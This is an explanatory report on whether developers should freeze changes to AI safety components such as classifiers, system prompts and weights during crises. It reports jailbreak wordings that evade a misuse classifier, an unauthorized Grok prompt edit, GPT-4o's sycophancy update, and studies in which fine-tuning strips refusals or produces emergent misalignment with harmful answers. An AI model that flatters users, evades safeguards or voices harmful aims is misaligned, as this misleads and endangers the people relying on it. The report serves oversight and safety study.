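# Freezing or restricting changes to safety-relevant AI components in periods of elevated risk

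## What a change freeze is and which parts of an AI system it covers

A change freeze is a time-limited rule that forbids some or all changes to a working system, or requires prior approval for them. Retailers, payment firms and cloud companies use freezes to avoid breaking anything on their busiest days. In AI, a freeze would apply to safety components, which are the parts of an AI system whose failure would let it cause serious harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack. Developers can usually change these parts whenever they like, often without telling their customers. Governments and developers have so far only partly answered whether that freedom should shrink while danger is high, and who should decide.

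In a hypothetical case based on real details, an electricity grid operator uses an assistant built on a large language model to handle requests for planned maintenance. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has piloted such a tool with the software firm OATI, as Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* gives the example of an operator who has 200 outages to evaluate and hundreds of procedure documents. The assistant picks out the few relevant passages. OATI hosts the tool in its own data centers.

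If the assistant were in use in August 2026, it would be running during a wave of attacks on American water systems, which Sabin (2026) described in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*. Sabin also cited a report in The Telegraph that a break-in by Iran-backed hackers had led a British power plant to shut down for four days. American officials warned that attackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in such facilities. The damage was limited, with changed water pressure in some towns and precautionary advice to boil water, but nobody could have known in advance that it would be.

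In the hypothetical, the vendor learns that attackers have found wordings that get past its misuse classifier, a separate model that reads each request and blocks those that look like preparation for an attack. The vendor has a replacement ready and wants to install it that night. The new classifier might stop the attackers, but it might also start blocking the operator's own engineers, because a legitimate question about isolating a protective relay reads much like a hostile one. The operator has not tested the new classifier and may never learn that the vendor installed it. The vendor intends the swap as a tightening change, which makes a safeguard stricter. A loosening change makes a safeguard more permissive or removes it. A new classifier can easily do both, by catching more of one kind of request and less of another.

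US officials have linked rushed software updates to recent outages in Microsoft services, American air traffic and an internal National Security Agency network, according to a Financial Times analysis relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* ("We will see loss of life").

The operator already works under a change freeze for its physical equipment. CAISO's *Grid Emergencies History Report 1998 to Present* records "Restricted Maintenance Operations" from 06:00 on 20 January 2025 to 23:59 the next day, because forecasters expected high winds and dry conditions. CAISO's *Allowable Maintenance Activities During Restricted Maintenance Operations* (2025) lists work that staff may usually still do during these periods with CAISO's approval, such as maintaining monitoring equipment, or testing protective relays if an equivalent set stays in service. CAISO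 may allow other work if the threat to the grid is minimal, if staff can adequately mitigate the risk, or if leaving the work undone would be riskier. The last condition fits the vendor's classifier well, but the procedure covers transmission and generation facilities, and nobody applies it to a software vendor's filter.

### The parts that keep a deployed system safe

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) divides the controls on an AI system's use into those built into the software and those built into the procedures through which people access it. A developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses can remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis. Both kinds of control are safety components that can change, and the table lists the main ones. The times in the table are rough estimates based on what each change involves,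 and they exclude testing.

| Component | How the developer changes it | How fast | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the learned numbers that produce every answer | Trains a new version and swaps the files | Days to months to make; minutes to swap in a version that already exists | The developer; outsiders can sometimes infer it by repeated probing |
| Refusal training: the model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests | Trains further on examples of good and bad answers, which alters the weights | Hours to weeks | The developer; users may notice different refusals |
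| System prompt: standing instructions that precede each conversation | Edits text | Minutes | The developer; users only if it publishes the prompt or someone leaks it |
| Input and output classifiers: separate models that screen requests and answers | Installs a new classifier, or moves the score at which the present one blocks | Minutes for the score; days or weeks for a new classifier | The developer; users see a block but not its cause |
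| Monitors: software and staff that look for misuse across many conversations | Rewrites detection rules or reassigns reviewers | Minutes to days | The developer |
| Logging: the records that monitors and investigators rely on | Changes what the system stores and for how long | Minutes | The developer, and an auditor with access |
| Tool permissions: whether the system may run code, send messages or open files | Edits settings | Minutes | The developer; often the customer, whose tool appears or stops working |
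| Access rules: who may use the system, for what and how much | Changes account tiers, vetting or terms of use | Minutes for one account; weeks for a new vetting process | The customers affected; everyone, if the developer publishes the rules |

Most of the last column depends on the developer alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements of what outsiders can see. Companies that sell access to models commonly offer "version-pinned" endpoints, addresses supposed to serve the same model every time. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the endpoint has changed. They counted 37 suspected changes at seven providers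 and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

Other kinds of probing can also detect changes. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), researchers made five types of change, one at a time, to a model they hosted themselves, while a separate program checked it every hour. The program detected every change at the next check except a small cut in temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is), which took 18 checks to detect.

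Neither result helps the grid operator much. Chauvin and colleagues' method can detect that something changed but not what. It also needs word probabilities, which were returned by only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on a large gateway service. The method would probably miss a new misuse classifier that runs beside the model, or a shorter retention period for logs, because neither is likely to change the model's answer to the prompt "x".

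### Kinds of change

A rule that forbids "changes" has to specify which ones, and the everyday words for them overlap. Retraining means running the training process again to produce new weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights with further examples. Patching replaces faulty software, or a single component such as a classifier, with a corrected version. Reconfiguration alters settings, such as a blocking score, a system prompt, or a list of permitted tools, without changing the components themselves. Rollback returns the system to an earlier version that the developer has tested and used. Disabling switches a component off, which can make the system safer if the component is a tool that attackers abuse, or more dangerous if it is a monitor.

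Some common operations don't fit any of these words well. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists quantization and distillation among the changes that deployed models undergo. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves money. Distillation trains another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the original. A provider that swaps in a quantized copy at peak hours hasn't retrained anything, but its customers are using a slightly different model. It is also hard to define a small change. Chauvin and colleagues found that one step of fine-tuning moved the weights of a small model about 3,000 times less with LoRA, a popular and more efficient method, than with ordinary fine-tuning. Anyone writing a freeze that exempts "minor" updates would need to specify how to measure them, and distance between weights is a poor guide to danger.

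### Why frozen weights are not enough

Freezing only the weights would leave much of what a user encounters open to change, although they seem the natural thing to freeze because they are the expensive part and what people mean by "the model". Shevlane gives an example using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. An application places a few sample questions and answers before whatever the user types. Two are mathematics questions with correct answers, and one is a question about a presidential election, to which the sample answer is that the assistant only discusses mathematics. The developer hopes the model will follow the pattern and decline to discuss anything else. Deleting those few lines removes the restriction without changing any weights.

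Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X encountered a version of xAI's Grok running on a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Freezing the model's weights would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the changes were to the system prompt.

Software engineers learned long before language models that developers can get around limits on launches by changing settings. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its book on running large services, says that when an operations team puts reviews in front of every launch, developers hold fewer "launches" and more "flag flips", in which they change a setting to turn on code that is already in place. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* counts configuration changes as changes, since even a small one can set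 off a hidden fault. GitLab's *Change Management* includes labels that block feature flags as well as deployments. To be effective, an AI freeze would also have to cover prompts, thresholds, permissions and logging, which are the parts that outsiders see least.

### Hosted and static deployment

All this assumes a hosted deployment, in which the system runs on servers the developer controls and can update at any time. In a static deployment, a fixed copy runs in the customer's own environment, and the developer cannot change it without the customer's cooperation. Shevlane calls these cloud-based and local deployment, and prefers cloud-based for safety. The developer of a hosted system can monitor for misuse, block offending users, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. A customer with a static copy may be able to fine-tune the model or remove its safety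 features, and the developer has no direct way to notice.

A freeze therefore restricts different people depending on whether the system is hosted or static. Freezing a hosted system limits the developer and temporarily gives up the flexibility that Shevlane valued. With a static system, the developer already has no access to the customer's copy, so the open question is whether the customer may alter it or refuse an update that repairs it. The distinction matters politically because a vendor's power over a model in military use was an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

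The company that hosts a model is not always the one that developed it. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues recorded, 34 affected open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Third parties host many of these models, and a freeze that bound only the developer would not cover those hosts.

### Where change freezes come from

Google's reliability engineers attribute roughly 70 percent of outages to changes in a live system. Making fewer changes should therefore reduce outages, at least for a while. This is the reason for freezing changes in weeks when an outage would be much worse than usual.

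Orosz (2023), in *Code Freezes*, found that large technology companies commonly stop deployments in Thanksgiving week, because of Black Friday sales, and between Christmas and New Year, when the people who could repair a fault are on holiday. Amazon has two grades of freeze. On "Restricted" days, automatic blocks stop deployments and a director must approve exceptions. On "Blocked" days, which Amazon usually announces at short notice during an outage or other large operational event, exceptions need a vice-president's approval. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, running experiments may continue through a freeze but new ones may not start. Mastercard freezes its payment software to keep payments stable on peak shopping days, according to Benson (2024) in *Holiday code freeze best practices to help your development team*. The retail supplier Rezolve forbids downgrades as well as upgrades during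 its Black Friday freeze, so even a rollback needs an exception.

Stanford University IT's *University IT Freeze Information* sets a freeze on all its changes from 5 to 18 June 2026, around graduation, and from 27 August to 18 September, for the closing of the year's accounts. Ordinary changes and security patches below high severity must wait. A high-severity patch needs an exception, and whoever requests one must explain why the change cannot wait, whom it affects, and what would happen if it went wrong. Repairs to a service during a major incident need no exception.

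Engineers disagree about how well freezes work. Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, argues that the instinct to slow down after an outage can make the next one more likely. Delayed changes can also cause problems if they all go out soon after a freeze ends. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident in which a restriction on updates to network equipment expired and the waiting updates resumed within a short period. The surge, together with an earlier change that had slowed processing, overwhelmed a control service.

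The larger difficulty in applying the practice to AI is that a Black Friday freeze guards against accidents, whereas misuse classifiers face attackers who study them for weaknesses. Developers modify models partly in response to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. Most software freezes also follow a calendar known months ahead. CAISO's restrictions and Amazon's "Blocked" days are closer to what an AI freeze would need, because conditions trigger them.

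### What a change freeze is not

A change freeze keeps the deployed system unchanged while research continues. Pausing the training of new models is a different measure, and a more familiar one since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026. It holds back future systems but leaves the developer free to alter the ones already in use.

Withdrawing a model ends the service. The grid operator would lose its assistant during the attacks, and its staff would go back to searching the procedures by hand. Under a freeze, the assistant keeps running with whatever weaknesses it has.

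A developer might also promise not to amend its published safety policy for a period, but that freezes only the policy's wording. If the policy says only that the developer screens requests for misuse, the developer can raise the score at which its classifier blocks requests, and so let far more through, while the policy remains accurate.

As of October 2026, no government or developer appears to have a complete scheme in force, and no published proposal appears to describe one. A complete scheme would declare a period of elevated risk, limit changes to named safety components during that period, provide for urgent repairs, and let an outsider check compliance. Several of these parts exist separately. OpenAI assigns its models capability levels, such as "High" and "Critical", which grade what a model could do. CAISO's restrictions work like an alert level, which grades how dangerous current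 conditions are, whatever the equipment. American medical-device regulators accept pre-approved change plans, which describe in advance the changes a manufacturer may make without asking again. Software companies have freezes with working procedures for exceptions, and outside researchers can detect some changes to hosted models. In the hypothetical case, none of this would require the vendor to notify the grid operator before replacing the classifier.

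## The risk of changing a safety component and the risk of leaving it unchanged

The vendor in the hypothetical case has to weigh the risk of installing its new classifier against the risk of waiting. The risk of installing an update is well documented, because companies have had to explain several updates that went badly wrong and researchers have measured how retraining changes a model's behavior. It is much harder to find out how many attacks a delayed repair would have stopped if it had been installed sooner.

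### Faults that testing missed

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update that crashed the Windows computers that received it. The company reversed the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million devices by then. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. Of the nearly 1,100 internet-based services they examined, 239 had a direct role in patient care. The reversal protected computers that had not yet received the update but came too late for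 those that had already crashed. Ten days later, on 29 July, the company reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were online again.

This was a tightening change. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* says the update targeted a newly observed way that attack tools were using named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. The template for this kind of update had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied values for only 20. Four earlier updates from the same template had worked because they put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never needed to look for the missing value. One of the July updates required a specific value in that field, and the software crashed Windows when it tried to read a 21st value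 that did not exist. A validation program had passed the file because it also assumed there would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike put full releases of its software through automated and manual testing, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update took a faster route, which the company had built to keep up with attackers. The update carried configuration data instead of code, had less testing, and went out without a staged rollout. A vendor would want a fast route for updating misuse classifiers for the same reason, and would be tempted to test those updates less.

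In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways without catching the problem. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

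The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty model for around five days. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update had liked it, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and the company overruled them, a decision it later called wrong.

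OpenAI wanted to make the model more helpful and improve its personality, not change a safety component, but retraining altered the same weights that hold the model's safety training. A freeze only on changes labeled "safety" would have allowed this update, and freezing all changes, including rollbacks, would have stopped OpenAI from reverting it.

### Changes that got around review

In May 2025, somebody changed xAI's chatbot without going through the review process, so better testing would not have helped. The person edited the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat. The edit told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that users who asked about a photograph of a dog or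 a baseball player received long passages about "white genocide" in South Africa. The behavior stopped within a few hours and many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

xAI called the edit unauthorized, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the person responsible had managed to circumvent the company's existing checks. xAI restored the old prompt. It also promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watching Grok's answers around the clock. It had given a similar explanation in February, when a changed prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. On that occasion, The Decoder found, Grok's answers stayed milder even after xAI had removed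 the offending lines. The company may have been using other controls as well, so restoring a prompt does not prove that a developer has restored the behavior.

Less than two months after those promises, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to supporting code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July accidentally restored a set of old instructions. These instructions were to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code and reworked the system around it.

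xAI's explanation may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each change contributed. If xAI's explanation is right, a rule requiring review of every prompt edit could have missed the problem, because the fault would have been in the code that determined which instructions reached the model.

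### Retraining can damage other safeguards

The Grok incidents involved text that staff could read and delete. Retraining is harder to inspect, and it can change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models trained to refuse harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on different kinds of examples. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 score every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

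Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, weakened refusals less, but this result matters more for a change freeze. The researchers suggested that the model might be forgetting its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for caution. The models tested are now far out of date, and the study was about customers who adapt a model for their own use. A developer can rerun its refusal tests before release, and would probably catch a large drop in refusals.

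Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which would be easier to miss. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it differs from weakened refusals because the model volunteers the harmful material. The rate of such answers was 20 percent on eight questions that the team picked out afterwards, but 6 percent on 48 questions that it had fixed in advance.

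Those two rates come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with published weights. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two to exclude harm that any fine-tuning might cause. The models completed 240 open-ended sentences, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun.

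GPT-4o became worse again, by 13.4 percentage points on this test and 23.1 on a test of deception. But only two of the 12 other models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one. The two that failed in both runs each have more than 200 billion weights, so the effect may be a greater risk in large models, which developers also tend to use for demanding work.

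Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no significant misalignment, but its alignment deteriorated sharply after that. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. They could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, but making each training step much smaller removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss in task performance.

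Researchers disagree about how well such repairs hold up. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three mitigations used in production lowered the rate of misalignment, but it could still reappear in particular contexts, some of them innocent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points to several methods that quickly realign an affected model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. A few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this effect to differences in the length of the training answers.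 After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly push the models back and forth between good and bad behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says nobody has settled why such narrow training has such broad effects, and cites a finding that measured rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

No sensible vendor would train its product on deliberately insecure code, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often a normal update goes wrong. They do show that a developer can test the behavior it meant to change, get a good result, and still have damaged something else, which is close to what happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy. The risk is greater when the vendor retrains the assistant to refuse the attackers' requests than when it swaps its misuse classifier, because swapping the classifier leaves the assistant's weights unchanged.

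### Users who don't know about the change

An update that works as its developer intended can still cause harm if users don't know the system has changed. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where an expert user cannot say why the system answers an input differently than an earlier version did. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that people learn to use a system safely by working with it, finding out when to trust it, when to check it and which of its warnings to take seriously. If it then changes without their knowledge, they keep relying on habits that fit the old version.

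The main example is an invented hospital system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist center, or wait and reassess. The hospitals upgrade the software in their CT scanners, which slightly alters the images. The provider retrains the model on recent cases to compensate, and its overall accuracy improves a little. But the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations change more often in borderline cases. A junior doctor who doesn't know this keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred. The provider can show that the system met its required standard throughout, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

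Suppose the grid operator's engineers have learned that the assistant reliably finds every procedure that applies to an outage. If the vendor's new classifier blocks some passages about protective relays, an engineer who doesn't see a relay procedure may assume that none exists.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that halting updates altogether is not viable, because the world in which a system works keeps changing and an unchanged system fits it less and less well. They also reject announcing every update, since users would soon ignore the notices. Instead, they would have the provider track qualities such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. If the measurements fall below an agreed level, the provider must act, for example by rolling the system back. If they stay within that level but differ enough from those taken at first deployment, the provider must tell users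 what has changed. The simplest way to calculate the overall change is to add up the differences between the old and new measurements. Because the comparison is always with the first deployment, a series of updates can require a notice even if each one is too small to require its own.

The scheme depends on which measurements the provider tracks. In the stroke example, overall accuracy went up, so a provider that tracked only overall accuracy would see no reason to warn anyone. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the measurements and thresholds to be chosen for each use, and they have not tested the scheme on clinicians.

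Their objection to halting updates is stronger against a permanent halt than against a freeze of a few weeks. They give no estimate of how quickly an unchanged system becomes unreliable, which must vary greatly between a hospital scanner and a filter under attack. A short freeze also has an advantage over a notice, because people dealing with an emergency have little time to read about changes or learn new habits. But a freeze would work only if the system's surroundings also stayed the same. In the hospital, the trouble began with the scanners, which a freeze on the AI model would not cover.

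### Comparing the two risks

A simple calculation shows what a decision about a freeze depends on. Suppose that a freeze would last T days and block n changes. Each change has a probability q of adding a serious fault that testing has missed, and a fault of this kind does harm C. Meanwhile, attackers succeed at an average rate of r per day in ways that the blocked repairs would have prevented, and each success does harm D. The unit of harm can be anything, such as dollars or hours of lost service, as long as C and D use the same one. The freeze lowers expected harm when

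n × q × C > T × r × D

The left side is the expected harm that the freeze prevents, and the right side is the expected harm that it allows. The numbers in the table are invented. In the first row, the freeze blocks four changes, each with a 2 percent chance of a fault that would cause a harm of 100. The freeze lasts 30 days, and preventable attacks occur once every 100 days on average, each causing a harm of 20.

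| Situation | Harm from changing: n × q × C | Harm from waiting: T × r × D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4 × 0.02 × 100 = 8 | 30 × 0.01 × 20 = 6 | Freeze |
| Attacks succeed twice as often | 4 × 0.02 × 100 = 8 | 30 × 0.02 × 20 = 12 | Allow the changes |
| A crisis makes both kinds of harm five times worse | 4 × 0.02 × 500 = 40 | 30 × 0.01 × 100 = 30 | Freeze, as at the start |
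| Attacks succeed twice as often, and both kinds of harm are five times worse | 4 × 0.02 × 500 = 40 | 30 × 0.02 × 100 = 60 | Allow the changes |
| Attacks succeed twice as often, and hurried testing doubles the chance of a fault | 4 × 0.04 × 100 = 16 | 30 × 0.02 × 20 = 12 | Freeze |

The answer changes when r passes about 0.013, or one preventable attack every 75 days. A vendor would struggle to estimate r that closely, because it can count the requests its classifier blocks but not the ones that get through unnoticed. The chance of a fault is no easier to estimate. It can't be calculated from the incidents described above, because they are well known only because something went wrong, and vendors rarely publish reports on updates that worked.

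Shortening the freeze doesn't necessarily help. If the vendor produces changes at a steady pace, a freeze half as long blocks half as many, so the risk avoided by blocking changes and the risk of leaving the component unchanged fall together. A shorter freeze is better if attacks become more frequent as word of the weakness spreads, because the later days of a freeze then do more harm than the early ones.

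The formula also overstates the benefit of a freeze because it assumes that a fault in a blocked change never does harm. The vendor will usually install the same change once the freeze ends, so the freeze only delays the fault until a calmer time. If a fault does harm of 100 during the crisis and 50 afterwards, the freeze in the first row reduces harm by 4 instead of 8, which no longer outweighs its downside of 6. To get the full benefit, the vendor would have to use the delay to find and fix the faults.

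Deciding on each change separately brings a bigger improvement. Suppose one of the four is the classifier repair, which would stop all the preventable attacks, and the other three are routine. Blocking all four has an expected loss of 6, and allowing all four has an expected loss of 8. Installing the repair and blocking the rest has an expected loss of 1 × 0.02 × 100, or 2. With these numbers, a freeze with a well-chosen exception is much better than either a complete freeze or no freeze.

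### What a crisis would have to change

High stakes alone are not a reason for developers to leave a safety component unchanged, as the third row of the table shows. If a crisis makes every failure five times as harmful, that applies to a successful attack as well as to a faulty update. The multiplier appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so the right decision stays the same, although a wrong one does more harm than before.

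A crisis may weaken the case for a freeze, because attackers may be more active, as they were against American water systems in August 2026. That raises r and makes waiting riskier. The case for a freeze therefore depends on the crisis also making changes more dangerous relative to waiting, most plausibly through hurried testing, pressure on insiders or harm that is harder to undo.

Hurried testing would raise q, the chance that a change carries an undetected fault. CrowdStrike's crash is good evidence that a lightly tested protective update can do enormous damage, but not that crises lead to such updates, because the company sent this one as part of its regular operations. The Financial Times analysis that linked rushed updates to outages is more directly relevant. If haste is the problem, a developer could also release changes in stages. CrowdStrike has since adopted this method, sending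 an update to a small group of computers first and to more if nothing goes wrong. It also lets customers choose when to take these updates. In the example, if a trial on 5 percent of customers revealed every fault, the expected harm from the four changes would fall from 8 to 0.4, plus the harm from a short delay to the repair. Staging works best for faults as visible as a crash. OpenAI also tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but those users liked it, so the trial didn't reveal the update's faults.

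Pressure on insiders could also raise q. In a crisis, an employee, an executive or an outside party may want a safeguard loosened quickly and without much discussion. The Grok edit of May 2025 shows that one person can bypass a company's review and that the result can reach the public within hours. This incident also happened in ordinary times, so the claim that crises make such edits more likely is a reasonable guess with little evidence. The risk of such edits supports only a freeze that is enforced, because someone determined to loosen a safeguard would ignore a rule that exists only on paper. It gives no reason to delay a repair that has been properly reviewed.

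Harm that is harder to undo would raise C without necessarily raising D. The incidents differ widely in this respect. xAI could switch its bot off, and OpenAI needed about a day to bring back the old model. CrowdStrike reversed its update in just over an hour, but some of its customers were still recovering more than a week later. Recovery time depends on the resources the customer still has, which may be limited during an emergency. If a new classifier began blocking the grid operator's engineers on a normal day, they could search the procedures by hand while they waited for the vendor to fix it. During the attacks, the same engineers might have dozens of outages to deal with and nobody free to search.

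## How risk levels are defined and who declares them

A freeze that applies only in a crisis needs somebody to decide when the crisis begins and ends. Many risk ratings for AI already exist, but their names are easy to confuse. OpenAI rates the cybersecurity abilities of some models as "High", the European Union's AI Act calls some uses of AI "high-risk", and American officials can rate a cyberattack as "High" on a federal severity scale. Only the cyberattack rating depends on events in the outside world.

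### Models, uses and periods

A capability level rates what a model could do, and developers try to measure this without safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. The assistant's capability level therefore stays the same if the grid operator's vendor replaces its misuse classifier, even if the new one turns out to block nothing, and whether or not anyone is attacking the grid at the time.

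A system's legal risk class depends on its purpose. The AI Act's list of high-risk purposes includes screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and helping to run the electricity supply safely. A European grid operator's AI assistant might be high-risk if it helped to control the network, but probably not if it only looked up documents. A wave of attacks would not change its classification.

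An alert level, which grades a period, rises because something has happened or a forecaster expects it to, and falls when the danger passes.

| | Capability level | Legal risk class | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | A model | A use | A period |
| Example | OpenAI's "Critical" | The AI Act's "high-risk" | CAISO's restricted maintenance operations |
| What raises it | New test results | A new purpose, or a change in the law | An attack, a forecast or another event |
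| What ends it | Usually nothing, while the model stays in use | A new purpose, or a change in the law | The danger passes, or the notice expires |

Only an alert level can switch a temporary freeze on and off. A capability level can help decide which models the freeze covers, since there is little point in freezing the safeguards of a model too weak to help an attacker.

### The levels that developers use now

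OpenAI grades models on three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. The grades concern severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is rated Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

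A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on the model. For each test, it has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which considers them along with everything else it knows. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a study by an outside evaluator. The chief executive, or a person they name, makes the final decision. Company leaders also appoint the group's members and can act without consulting it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions,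 and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI has been planning to replace these rules since August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates back to 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices. A month later, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version of the rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before it is released to the public. The company does not appear to have published a new set of levels by then. A separate OpenAI document from May (2026) explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law,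 and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Anthropic's early policies centered on AI Safety Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels. A model that reached a given capability needed the safeguards of the next level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July and apparently the latest, moves these levels to an appendix. Its main text covers a roadmap of safety work and regular Risk Reports, in which the company argues its case one threat at a time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the new policy's basic design principle. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 dropped Anthropic's promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

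Anthropic still has thresholds, but it changes them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) revises the previous report's thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic writes these reports itself. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, can request an outside review of them and approve the reviewers.

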